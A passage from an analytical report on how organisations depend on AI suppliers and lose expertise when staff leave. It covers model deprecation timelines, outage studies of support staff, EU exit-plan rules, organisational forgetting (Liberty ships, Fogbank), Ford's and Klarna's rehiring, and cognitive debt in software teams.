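| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 42 | 18 short | 12 to spare |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 130 | 70 to spare | 100 to spare |
| GPT-4o | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 65 | 5 to spare | 35 to spare |

An older version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice before retiring a model, and the current one promises at least 60 days. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, but it gave GPT-4o users three months' notice. Retirement dates may also differ for customers who use a model through another company's cloud service.

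Whether an insurer can meet the deadline depends equally on how many people know the work and how long each workflow takes. A deadline that six people could manage would be impossible if the insurer cut the team to three. The task also recurs. If the supplier retires a model every year, 180 person-days is more than a quarter of three people's working time. But if the insurer already had good automatic tests and needed only half a day for each workflow instead of three days, three people could finish in ten days.

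### Support staff without their assistant

Using AI heavily does not always leave people unable to work without it. The best evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), which studied 5,172 customer support staff at a large American software company. The company introduced an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model, to different staff at different times. The assistant followed customer chats and suggested replies, which staff could use, edit or ignore. Staff with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least skilled and least experienced resolved about 30% more.

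The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or a few hours. Chats during large outages were still 15–25% shorter than before the company introduced the assistant, compared with 10–15% shorter in normal periods. If staff had merely been copying its suggestions, their chats should have become as slow as before. Staff were hardly faster than their old baseline if an outage came one month after they got the assistant, but clearly faster after three months. Those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start kept the gains, while those who had often ignored them did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that staff had learned from the suggestions.

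The estimates are noisy because outages were rare, and customers may have had different problems during outages. The only available measure for these periods was how long chats lasted, and a fast answer may be a bad one. A few hours without the tool is also a much easier test than a week without it.

The assistant's design probably also matters. Even when it worked normally, it made no suggestions in 30–40% of chats, so staff regularly practised without it. They were also responsible for every conversation. A claims agent that reads the file, decides the claim and writes the letter gives a handler much less to learn from. The study therefore shows that people can avoid dependence when they keep doing the work, but it provides little evidence about products that do the work for them.

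### Switching the tool off for a week

Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, ask whether a team would perform as well as it did before adoption if its AI assistant stopped working for a week. An organisation can test this by switching the tool off for a week and comparing finished work, errors and tasks nobody attempted with its records from before adoption.

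When a team loses access to AI, it may do less than it did with AI but as much as it did before adoption. In that case, it has only lost a useful tool for a while. If it does less than it did before adoption, it has lost some of its own ability or some of its people. Riva and colleagues also distinguish what people can do alone from what they can do with AI, since one can fall while the other rises.

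Suppose the claims team receives 400 claims a week and settles all of them with the agent, but only 240 without it. A week without the agent leaves a backlog of 160. If the team can settle 440 claims a week once the agent returns, it clears the backlog in four weeks. If it can settle only 410, it needs 16 weeks. A team may therefore pass the test, because its handlers can still do the job, but have too little spare capacity to recover quickly.

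Oh and colleagues had ten frequent users of language models in South Korea give up the models for four working days and keep diaries. The participants put tasks off, abandoned some of them or accepted lower standards. They often underestimated how long work would take without AI. Some turned to other people for help and found it better than a model's. One junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

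The study had only ten participants, six of them students. The researchers chose people who scored as dependent on language models, so the results probably overstate the disruption a typical office would face. But one student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, so the study may have missed some of the worst disruption. Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as signs that people had adapted their working habits, not that their skills had declined, but a four-day study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

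Experimental results are also mixed. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,222 participants in which people who lost an AI assistant after about ten minutes solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had it. In another, 133 patent lawyers used AI for three months and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers kept most of the advantage, while juniors showed no average gain. The juniors had improved more while they had the tool, so their assisted work would have been a poor guide to their performance in an outage.

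A week without any AI also tests more than the fourth premise. Some of Oh and colleagues' participants preferred switching from ChatGPT to Grok over asking a colleague, which suggests that they depended on AI in general rather than on one product. The insurer could test dependence on a single supplier by spending one week using a rival's product and another without any AI.

### Cheaper switching and older dependencies

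One reply to the critics is that switching is becoming easier and cheaper. Models accept instructions in ordinary language, so most prompts will at least run on a rival's model. AI can also do some of the migration work. A feature in OpenAI's Codex migrates a customer's software to a newer OpenAI model, and similar tools could adapt software to connect to another supplier's model. Competition also helps. The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and other companies are offering discounts to customers who are tired of pricing changes and have become choosier about what they buy.

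This reply is convincing for software connections and simple tasks, but weaker for deciding whether the new model's answers are acceptable. OpenAI itself advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the results. Code can do much of that comparison when the answer is a number or a date, but a disputed storm claim needs a person who knows the work. Discounts can also increase dependence, because a customer who accepts one in return for a longer contract will find it harder to switch.

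Another reply is that organisations have always depended on some technology. An insurer could not work for a week without electricity, email or its policy database, and people accept this. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study similarly compared life without language models to life without a car, a dishwasher or Microsoft Word. On this view, the inability to work without AI only shows that it has become useful, and staying independent of it could cost more than an occasional week of disruption.

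The comparison is fair for outages, but AI models differ from electricity in other ways. Electricity is the same from any supplier and does not behave differently after an upgrade. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted only from August 2025 to August 2026, and its replacement could give different answers to the same question. AI may also take over judgement that staff used to exercise. An insurer that loses its database still has people who know what a fair settlement looks like, whereas one that loses its agent may not. Riva and colleagues argue that whether an organisation can access, control, check and transfer its knowledge matters more than whether that knowledge sits in people or in tools. By that standard, a well-documented database with regular backups is fairly safe to rely on, but an agent whose corrections nobody can export is not.

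### Exit plans

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (EUR-Lex), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan for the loss of important technology suppliers. Its strictest rules on suppliers cover technology services that support "critical or important functions".

Before signing a contract for such a service, a firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already relies on that supplier, or a closely connected one, for other important functions. It must also weigh the alternatives. The contract must guarantee that the firm gets its data back in an accessible format if the arrangement ends, and must set a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house.

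The firm needs an exit strategy that covers a supplier's failure, a decline in service quality and the end of the contract. It must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming clients. The Act requires firms to document their exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. An untested plan to move to another supplier would not be enough, because nobody would know whether it worked.

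These rules fit the withdrawal of a whole product better than a change of model. If the insurer's supplier replaces the model inside the agent, the contract continues with the service, so the transition period may not apply. The insurer would itself have to negotiate a longer notice period for model changes. It would also need to check which company's model each product runs on. The Act requires firms to weigh the risks of subcontracting, and a rival agent that runs on the same company's model would be a poor backup.

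Firms outside finance can adopt the cheaper parts of this voluntarily. They can keep prompts and tests in their own files, regularly export records in a format other software can read, and send a small share of real work through a second supplier. A set of past cases with agreed answers is probably the most valuable item, since it shortens retesting after every model change and makes rival products easier to compare.

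Bringing the work in-house is harder to prepare for through documentation alone. Even if the claims team had every file, prompt and test in order, it would still need enough handlers who can settle a storm claim from start to finish.

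## What leaves when skilled staff leave

The invented insurer had twenty handlers who could settle a storm claim from start to finish, and ten of them took redundancy. The fifth premise is that such departures remove knowledge that the organisation holds nowhere else. Testing it means checking whether the remaining staff, files or software hold what the leavers knew.

### Where an organisation keeps its knowledge

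An organisation's knowledge sits in its people, routines, records, structures and tools. In the claims team, the departures affect each of these differently.

| Where the knowledge sits | Example in the claims team | After ten experienced handlers leave |
|---|---|---|
| People | Knowing that the weather station lies in a sheltered valley | It goes with them unless a colleague knows it too |
| Routines | A second person looks at every payment | The step continues, but the new approver may not know what to look for |
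| Records | Claim files, surveyors' reports, the manual | They stay, though fewer people know which files matter |
| Structures | Juniors sit next to senior handlers and ask them questions | The desks stay, but there are fewer people to ask |
| Tools | The agent's prompts and the payment system's limits | They keep running, perhaps with nobody who remembers the reason for a limit |

When someone leaves, the organisation directly loses only what is in the first row, but its records and routines lose much of their value when nobody knows what they are for. Lynn Gribble, who studies organisations at the University of New South Wales, gives an example in UNSW BusinessThink's *Why AI job cuts risk weakening business judgement*. A lender might recheck every refused loan for three particular things because somebody once worked out that doing so changes its number of customers by 5%. After that person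 leaves, a new manager may scrap the check as a waste of time.

How much the insurer loses depends on how many people know each thing. Suppose ten of the twenty experienced handlers leave at random. A fact that only one of them knew has a 50% chance of being lost. The chance falls to 24% if two knew it and to 4% if four did. The team therefore keeps nearly all of its widely shared knowledge but loses much of what only one or two people knew, which is why the damage is confined to unusual claims.

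Redundancy offers often pay more for longer service and appeal to people close to retirement, so the handlers who accept them tend to be those with the most unusual knowledge.

### How fast organisations forget

Organisational forgetting is the loss of an organisation's knowledge over time, through disuse or departures. Economists usually model it with the equation *K* = *λL* + *q*, where *K* is this month's stock of knowledge, *L* is last month's, *λ* is the fraction the organisation retains, and *q* is the experience it gains this month, which researchers normally measure by output. If the claims team settles 1,000 claims a month and forgets 5% of its stock each month, the stock levels off at 20,000 claims' worth of experience, because the team then forgets as much as it learns.

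The best-known estimates come from Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers to a standard design during the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards' knowledge decayed by about 15–25% a month, according to a summary by César Hidalgo quoted by the blogger kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. Peter Thompson later rebuilt the data from National Archives records and allowed for changes in what the yards were building. His 2007 paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget*, found much slower forgetting, at a rate that "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimates at 3–6% a month.

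These monthly rates look fairly close together, but they compound into very different outcomes for a yard that stops building ships.

| Knowledge lost each month | Estimate | Left after one year | Left after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Argote, Beckman and Epple, upper | 3% | Less than 0.01% |
| 15% | Argote, Beckman and Epple, lower | 14% | 0.3% |
| 6% | Thompson, upper | 48% | 11% |
| 3% | Thompson, lower | 69% | 33% |
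| 0% | Thompson's "may well be zero" | 100% | 100% |

In this model, knowledge that is lost quickly is also rebuilt quickly. At a loss rate of 25% a month, a team starting from nothing recovers 82% of its normal stock of knowledge within six months, compared with 17% at a loss rate of 3%. A slow rate therefore helps an organisation that pauses its work, but delays recovery in one that loses half its knowledge in a single day. If the claims team lost half its stock through the redundancies and went on learning as before, it would be back to 98% after a year at the fast rate. At the slow rate, it would reach 65% after one year and 83% after three. If the agent decides most claims, the handlers may gain less new experience each month, which would slow the recovery further.

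The ship data may not measure knowledge very well. An earlier paper, Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn* (1997), examined Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker rose a lot there, but equipment per worker also rose, and quality fell, measured by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. A researcher who looks only at output will mistake gains from buying machinery and building worse ships for learning.

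Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) studied Lockheed's production of a wide-bodied airliner and found that a simple learning curve could not explain its costs, while a model that included forgetting fitted them better. According to an article from the Minneapolis Fed, the economists Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who had analysed the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 airliner in the 1980s, asked whether workers really forget when production slows or whether other disruptions push costs up.

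All these studies concern factories that slowed down or sped up, and attempts to link forgetting directly to staff turnover have had weak or mixed results. An insurer could not take a rate of forgetting from these studies and apply it to its claims team. They are still good reason to reject the claim that an organisation forgets almost everything within a year, at least while many of its staff remain and keep working.

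### Relearning how to make Fogbank

When people, records and equipment all go, the loss can be much greater. This happened in the American nuclear weapons programme with Fogbank, a classified material used in some warheads. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, investigated the case in 2009. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, needed Fogbank to refurbish an ageing warhead called the W76. The programme had made Fogbank in the 1980s but kept few records of how, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. It had also dismantled the production plant, apart from a small pilot plant for making test quantities.

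NNSA identified the danger when the refurbishment programme began in 2000. It planned to build a new plant early, to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime and to develop a substitute that was easier to make. It carried out all three plans late or only in part:

- The new plant opened about a year late, after a dispute over safety rules that the manager of the W76 programme had no authority to settle.
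- The pilot plant's work stopped after 2003 because NNSA had moved the money to other warheads, and it resumed on a smaller scale than planned.
- NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, delaying the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008. The $69 million overrun consisted of $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant and its technicians on standby.

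NNSA disputed part of this account. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied losing the recipe. It said that restarting any complex process is difficult, that retirements had made this one harder, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. GAO's findings also limit how much of the delay we can attribute to forgetting. GAO found that the plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed, so better management might have absorbed the time spent relearning.

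The historical records did not mention that the warheads needed an impurity in Fogbank. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the W76's nuclear components, described what happened in an article titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained" (cited in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*). According to the summary in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff reconstructed the process from the records and ran it in a modern plant, which produced purer Fogbank than the original. NNSA then had to change the process to put the impurity back.

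A handler knew about the weather station and could have mentioned it in an interview, but the people who made the original Fogbank may never have known that the impurity mattered. Their equipment and raw materials supplied it without anyone having to think about it, so no exit interview would have recorded it.

NNSA did recover, after a year's delay and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which campaigns against new warheads, takes the case as evidence that existing programmes can restore lost skills when somebody makes it a priority. A government weapons programme can survive that delay and expense, but many companies would lose their customers before they had relearned the process.

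### Ford's veteran engineers

Critics of rapid AI deployment cite Ford more often than any other case. In June 2026 the carmaker told reporters it had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to help solve its quality problems. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report, says many were former employees and others came from suppliers. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality car.

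The veterans train younger engineers, reprogram the AI tools, and run mandatory weekly design reviews where, before a part reaches the factory, they look for ways it could fail. Ford (2026) describes them as internal auditors who are free from daily production schedules. That freedom may matter as much as their experience, because an engineer with a production target has less time to look for faults in someone else's design.

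#### Whether AI had replaced them

Accounts differ on why Ford's experienced engineers left. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) says that experienced workers left before they could transfer their knowledge into the systems meant to replace them. It adds that Poon was vague about the reasons and that Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020. Quartz (2026) cites a BBC report that many of the most experienced engineers had gone before Ford could use their knowledge. The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary stating that Ford "replaced experienced engineers" with AI, but some of the news reports listed in the entry do not mention this.

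Ford's version is milder. In a statement quoted by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, the company said it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". The statement does not mention former employees or AI taking anyone's job. Ford's own article on its quality ranking gives the number as roughly 300. Nobody has published how many of the 350 had worked for Ford before, had been promoted from within, or had lost a job there.

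The dates also make it doubtful that AI simply replaced skilled staff. According to MENA TECH, Ford introduced its two best-known AI inspection systems in January and December 2024, after its three-year hiring of veterans had begun. The systems also do a different job. They check parts on the assembly line and can detect a loose hose, but they don't judge whether the hose was well designed. Poon's remark about design requirements suggests that the disappointing tools were used at the design stage, and Ford has said little about when it introduced those.

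The best-supported reading is that Ford let experienced engineers go for several reasons, gave too little attention to what they knew, and expected automated systems to do more than they could. That fits the fifth premise fairly well, but it does not establish that Ford dismissed engineers because AI could do their work.

#### How much of the improvement the veterans explain

Ford's results did improve. JD Power (2026), a research company, surveyed 78,514 American buyers and lessees of new cars after 90 days of ownership. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles and ranked first among mass-market brands, up from tenth the year before. Ford says this was 41 fewer problems than in 2025. The industry average fell by 17, to 175, so part of Ford's gain was shared across the industry. JD Power found that better cupholders contributed more to the industry's improvement than any other feature.

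Ford changed many other things in those years. In 2023 it put its engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality teams under one leader. It brought suppliers into design earlier, which it credits with a 30% fall in problems at vehicle launches, and it overhauled its software testing. Ford says the biggest improvement was in infotainment (screens, sound and phone connections) and that software drove that gain, so hardware engineers who review designs for mechanical failure are unlikely to have been the main reason.

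Ford also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, which should have made quality worse if losing experienced people always did harm. But some of what long-serving managers have learned is bad practice, or reasons why nothing can change. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* argues that companies need to forget the knowledge they should not keep as well as remember the rest. Ford seems to have discarded one kind of experience and paid to get another kind back.

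Ford does badly on recalls, which are a harder test than a survey of new owners. *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year* (Wehner and Genovese, 2025) reports that Ford issued far more recalls in 2025 than any other carmaker. The Next Web counted 51 more by late June 2026, covering over 11 million vehicles. Galhotra calls recalls a "lagging indicator", which is reasonable because many concern vehicles from before the changes. For the same reason, it will take years to find out whether the veterans' reviews prevent serious faults.

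#### Ford's continued use of AI

Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* that Ford considers AI very important to the quality gains when deep technical expertise accompanies it. The company never presented the hiring as a retreat from AI. One of its vision systems uses ordinary smartphones to check hose and electrical connections, and tells the operator about a fault before the part moves on. Ford runs it in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras.

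In some tasks the tools do better than the veterans could. Poon explains in Ford's *I'm the VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering. For Me, Quality is Personal* (2026) that engine tests produce hundreds of complicated traces a day, and that a person struggles to see when one is slightly different, while AI can compare it with thousands of earlier ones. Ford has an interest in showing that its AI spending was worthwhile, but the claim is plausible because AI is good at finding small deviations in large sets of measurements.

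### Klarna and Travelers

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, also reversed course. UNSW BusinessThink reports that Klarna cut about 700 jobs between 2022 and 2024, mainly in customer service, and that its AI assistant handled up to three-quarters of customer conversations at its peak. By early 2025, customers with complicated problems were becoming less satisfied. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor", and Klarna began recruiting human staff again.

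When Klarna publicised its AI assistant in February 2024, it said the software was doing work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents. This figure measures workload, and a company can reach it without dismissing 700 people, for instance by using fewer contractors or not replacing staff who leave.

Klarna's case also supports the fifth premise less strongly than critics tend to assume. Its customers wanted a person who could listen, use discretion and sort out unusual cases, and new recruits could presumably learn to do that. Nobody has shown that Klarna needed the particular people who had left. Ford, by contrast, looked for engineers with decades of experience in car design, whom it could not train in a few months. Klarna cut its human service capacity too far, a mistake that is expensive but fairly easy to correct.

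Some cuts appear to have lasted. Travelers had already cut staff at its claim call centres when it said in early 2026 that it would halve the number of centres, which it would be unlikely to do if it regretted the first cuts. Taking the first report of a claim also suits automation, because the questions are much the same each time and the system records the answers. Still, the evidence comes from the company's own chief executive, and a loss of rare knowledge could take several bad winters to show.

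Investors' reactions are a poor guide to whether job cuts have lasted. The share price of Block, an American payments company, jumped when it announced that it would trim staff because of AI, according to Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). The jump reflected what investors expected that day, before anyone could see how the company would cope.

### How common rehiring is

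Ford and Klarna attracted attention because they admitted a mistake, but two admissions cannot show how often such mistakes happen. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, an Associated Press article, that the frequency is hard to know, though rehiring has become common enough to earn a nickname, the "AI boomerang". Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a British company that makes recruitment tests, told her that companies tend to be quiet about these reversals because shareholders may have liked the original cuts. The cases that reach the news may therefore understate the number of reversals, and they do not show how many cuts succeeded.

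Three often-quoted sources try to provide a number or a trend, and all three sell related services. SHL surveyed 2,036 workers and reported in October 2026 that 19% of Americans had been replaced by AI and then asked to return. If that share applied to all American workers, it would be about 30 million people. Tilo (2026), in *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*, cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted 116,175 job cuts announced in the United States since January that employers blamed on AI. That is less than 0.1% of the workforce. Even if employers blame AI for only a small fraction of the jobs it displaces, the two figures cannot describe the same thing.

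The 19% makes more sense as a share of workers who say that AI replaced them. They would be a small part of the sample of 2,036, so the percentage would be imprecise. If there were 100 of them, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. Workers also often cannot know why an employer let them go, and respondents may count as "replaced" someone whose employer moved them to another job, or whose contract ended while the company was introducing AI.

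Hiring managers in finance, marketing, law and healthcare told Robert Half, a staffing firm, that they had hired people to do the same or similar work as jobs they had cut in connection with AI. They said the roles needed human oversight, relationship management or quality control. Managers know more than workers about the reasons for such decisions, but Robert Half earns money when companies hire. Hiring for similar work also covers more than rehiring the people who left. A firm that cuts ten bookkeepers and later hires two people to check the software's accounts would count, although the cuts may have been largely right.

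Gartner forecasts that half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire staff for similar functions by 2027. In September 2026, it also forecast that by 2029 companies will need to rehire 30% of the employees they laid off because of AI, often at a much higher cost. The forecasts are compatible because the first counts companies and the second counts employees, so a company that rehires only one in twenty of the people it laid off counts towards the first. If the second forecast is correct, 70% of the cuts will stand, which readers who quote it as proof of failure seem to overlook.

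All three sources also lack a baseline. Companies have long cut too deeply in downturns and hired again when business recovered. To show that AI-related cuts are unusually likely to fail, researchers would need to compare them with other cuts at similar firms over the same period. A useful study would follow a fixed list of companies from the day they announce cuts and record whether each refilled the jobs, whom it hired, and what it paid them.

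Rehiring can also fail to restore the lost knowledge. Beaumont says that many people do not want to return to an employer that dismissed them, and that those who consider it ask for more money. If the insurer tries to rehire its ten handlers and only three agree, it will pay more to recover only what those three know, and the handler who knew about the weather station may not be among them.

### Layoffs, AI spending and productivity

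Mark Ma and his colleagues tried to measure how AI-linked job cuts affect whole companies. They analysed hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years, along with company accounts and millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Announcements of AI investment and of AI-related job cuts rose together. The average stock market return on the layoff announcements was close to zero, and more than half of them drew a negative or near-zero reaction. Reviews that mentioned AI were much more negative than reviews in general, and firms whose employees felt better about AI were more productive.

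Ma concludes in *Fortune* that laying people off in the name of AI defeats its own purpose, because it damages the employee attitudes that productivity depends on. His evidence is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since employees at a productive, growing firm have less to fear from AI and more reason to write kindly about it. A third factor, such as good management, might also improve both attitudes and productivity. A stronger test would measure attitudes and productivity at the same firm before and after a layoff, and compare the change with that at similar firms that made no cuts.

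The near-zero stock market return is also ambiguous. Investors may have expected hidden costs to cancel the savings, as Ma suggests. They may instead have already guessed that the cuts were coming, or thought them too small to matter.

The larger difficulty for the fifth premise is that the study measures how employees feel, not what they know. If productivity falls after a layoff because the remaining staff have lost trust, an employer could in principle regain that trust, but better morale will not help much if the cause is that nobody knows how to handle an unusual case. The same limitation applies when UNSW BusinessThink infers from Gartner's finding on cuts and returns that companies sacrificed institutional knowledge for no measurable gain.

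### Cuts that AI did not cause

Some employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Gribble expects this to become more common when the economy weakens, because AI lets managers present ordinary cost-cutting as modernisation. She studied the job losses of the 1980s and 1990s and sees the same pattern of fewer people doing more work while quality declines unnoticed. Ford's salaried job losses are part of a wider contraction at Detroit's carmakers, which have cut more than 20,000 white-collar posts, and AI is at most one cause. The Census found that only 2% of American firms using AI had reduced employment because of it, which is another reason to be cautious about the more dramatic announcements.

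In other cases, companies cut jobs because of AI, but AI does not take over the work. Bussewitz reports that some companies cut jobs to free money for developing and deploying AI, and Ma found companies that laid people off before investing in it. An employer that dismisses twenty accountants to pay for a computing contract still has all of their work to do, at least until the new system is running.

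If a company rehires staff whom it dismissed to save money in a bad year, the reversal is little evidence of what AI can do. But skilled staff take their knowledge with them no matter why they leave. A claims team that loses ten experienced handlers to a recession or to retirement has the same gap as one that loses them to AI. The fifth premise therefore does not depend on AI having caused the departures, although the critics' wider argument about AI does.

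### Recording what experts know before they go

The strongest reply to the fifth premise is that AI can record what leavers know, so organisations no longer have to lose it. They can use a model to transcribe interviews, analyse years of emails and case notes, and question experts at length about each decision that departed from the manual. This would have captured what the handler knew about the weather station, provided that somebody had asked before the handler left.

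It would also be cheap. If each of the ten leavers spent two weeks going through unusual claims with a colleague and an AI interviewer, this would take 40 person-weeks, less than one handler works in a year. Rehiring even one of them would probably cost more.

Ford's experience partly supports this reply. Ford first relied on written design requirements. Like the claims manual, these left out much of what experienced people knew, and the results were disappointing. Ford then had veterans reprogram the tools and rebuild their training data, and says the tools became better at preventing faults. Software can therefore capture some of what experienced engineers know, if the engineers are there to put it in and to notice when the software gets it wrong.

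However, Ford had to bring in hundreds of people over three years, a much bigger undertaking than a round of exit interviews, and it kept them. Rosenholtz suspects Ford hired the veterans to train their own replacements, but the company says they also teach younger engineers, and they still run the weekly reviews. Nobody will know how much of their judgement the tools have captured until the tools are used without them.

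Handlers who know they are about to be made redundant also have little reason to spend their last weeks teaching the agent, and may reasonably think that doing so would help the employer make colleagues redundant too. An organisation that wants people's knowledge has to ask for it while they still expect to stay, or pay them for it when they leave. It also has to keep asking for it. Los Alamos, where scientists once had to reconstruct the Fogbank process from old records, now has a weapons information division and describes preserving, protecting and sharing knowledge as continuing work (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

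Knowledge is hardest to record when nobody is aware of it, as with the Fogbank impurity. AI might help where interviews cannot. A system like Ford's, which compares each engine test with thousands of earlier ones, could show that new batches of a material differ from old ones even if no expert had thought the difference important. This would work only if somebody had measured the old batches and kept the results.

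An insurer should test how well it has recorded its experts' knowledge while they are still there, because ten years later it may have nobody who can mark the test. It could ask junior handlers to settle fifty unusual past claims using the agent and the new notes, and have the departing experts mark the answers. If the juniors get the storm claims right and the subsidence claims wrong, the insurer should try to keep someone who understands subsidence.

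## Losing understanding of the work

The sixth premise is that dependence on AI and the loss of skilled staff together erode an organisation's understanding of its own work. Even an insurer that kept all twenty of its experienced handlers could lose its understanding of claims, because people who only approve an AI agent's proposals may stop following how decisions are made.

An organisation understands its work when its people can explain why they do it the way they do, notice a wrong result, change the work safely and repair it after a failure. In the claims team, somebody can say why hillside claims go to a surveyor, and somebody can spot a refusal that looks odd. When the insurer changes its rule on storm damage, somebody knows which other claims the change will affect. After a batch of wrong refusals, somebody can find the cause and correct the decisions. Different people can hold these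 abilities, as long as colleagues know whom to ask. A team can also have some of them without the others. For example, it may notice wrong refusals quickly because complaints rise, yet be unable to say what produced them.

### Two warnings from the 1980s

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers mainly produce a "theory" of their program, with the code and documents as by-products. By "theory" he meant the know-how that lets them explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world, justify its design, and judge how best to change it. Naur considered a program dead when the people who hold its theory leave, even if it still runs, and he argued that newcomers cannot rebuild the theory from documents alone.

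One of Naur's examples was a team that took over a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The team had full documentation and advice from the original programmers, but it still proposed additions that would have ruined the design. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simpler solutions. A couple of examples cannot show that documents are never enough, and AI can now read a large program and explain most of it in minutes. Its explanations are weakest on the unrecorded reasons for decisions, which Naur cared about most.

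The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves operators to monitor it and step in when it fails. Skill fades without practice, but the plant is usually behaving strangely when operators have to step in, so they need more skill than before despite having had less practice. Bainbridge also noticed that operators of the first automated plants relied on skills they had gained by working manually, which the next generation would not have. She suggested giving operators manual control for a short time in each shift, or practice on a simulator.

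Naur's argument suggests that new handlers will struggle to learn the job from the agent's case notes, and Bainbridge's suggests that even experienced handlers who stay will gradually forget how to do it.

### Four problems that are easy to confuse

People use "losing skills" for several different problems, which can occur separately and need different remedies.

| Problem | Where it sits | In the claims team |
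|---|---|---|
| Cognitive debt | The team | Nobody can explain the rule the agent applies to subsidence claims |
| Deskilling | A person who had the skill | A handler with fifteen years' experience no longer spots inflated invoices |
| Never acquiring the skill | A person who is learning | A handler who joined after the agent has never worked out the cause of any damage alone |
| Technical debt | The product | The agent's instructions contain dozens of patches, some of which conflict |

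Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that make later changes slower and more expensive. A team with tidy code can still have high cognitive debt, meaning that its members do not understand well how the code works, and tidying the code further will not teach them.

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) describes a team of students on an entrepreneurship course she taught. They built software quickly until week eight, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

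Storey adds a third category, intent debt, which covers goals, limits and reasons that a team never wrote down. In the claims team, this could be a £5,000 threshold for sending a surveyor, if nobody can justify the figure. The debts worsen each other, because newcomers misunderstand a system when its reasons aren't recorded, and people who misunderstand it make poor changes to it. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt, since it is good at cleaning up code and writing tests, but expects the other two to grow faster.

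Her explanation is that writing even bad code forces a programmer to build a partial mental model of it, whereas accepting generated code does not. She distinguishes handing over a defined task, such as checking spelling, from "cognitive surrender", accepting an answer with hardly any scrutiny. According to research she cites, surrender also raises people's confidence when the answer is wrong, so a team may think it understands its system better than it does.

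The student team's case does not show that AI was the cause, because beginners in a hurry have always built software they could not explain. Storey says that the problem is not new and that a team may choose it to get a product out, but she argues that AI makes it grow faster and harder to detect.

### Finding faults in one's own code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested Storey's explanation in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, published in November. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short program by hand and another with an AI chat assistant, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in all three programs and asked the participants to find them without AI. The participants did not know about this test in advance, so they had no special reason to memorise their code.

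| Program | Share of planted faults found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the assistant | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

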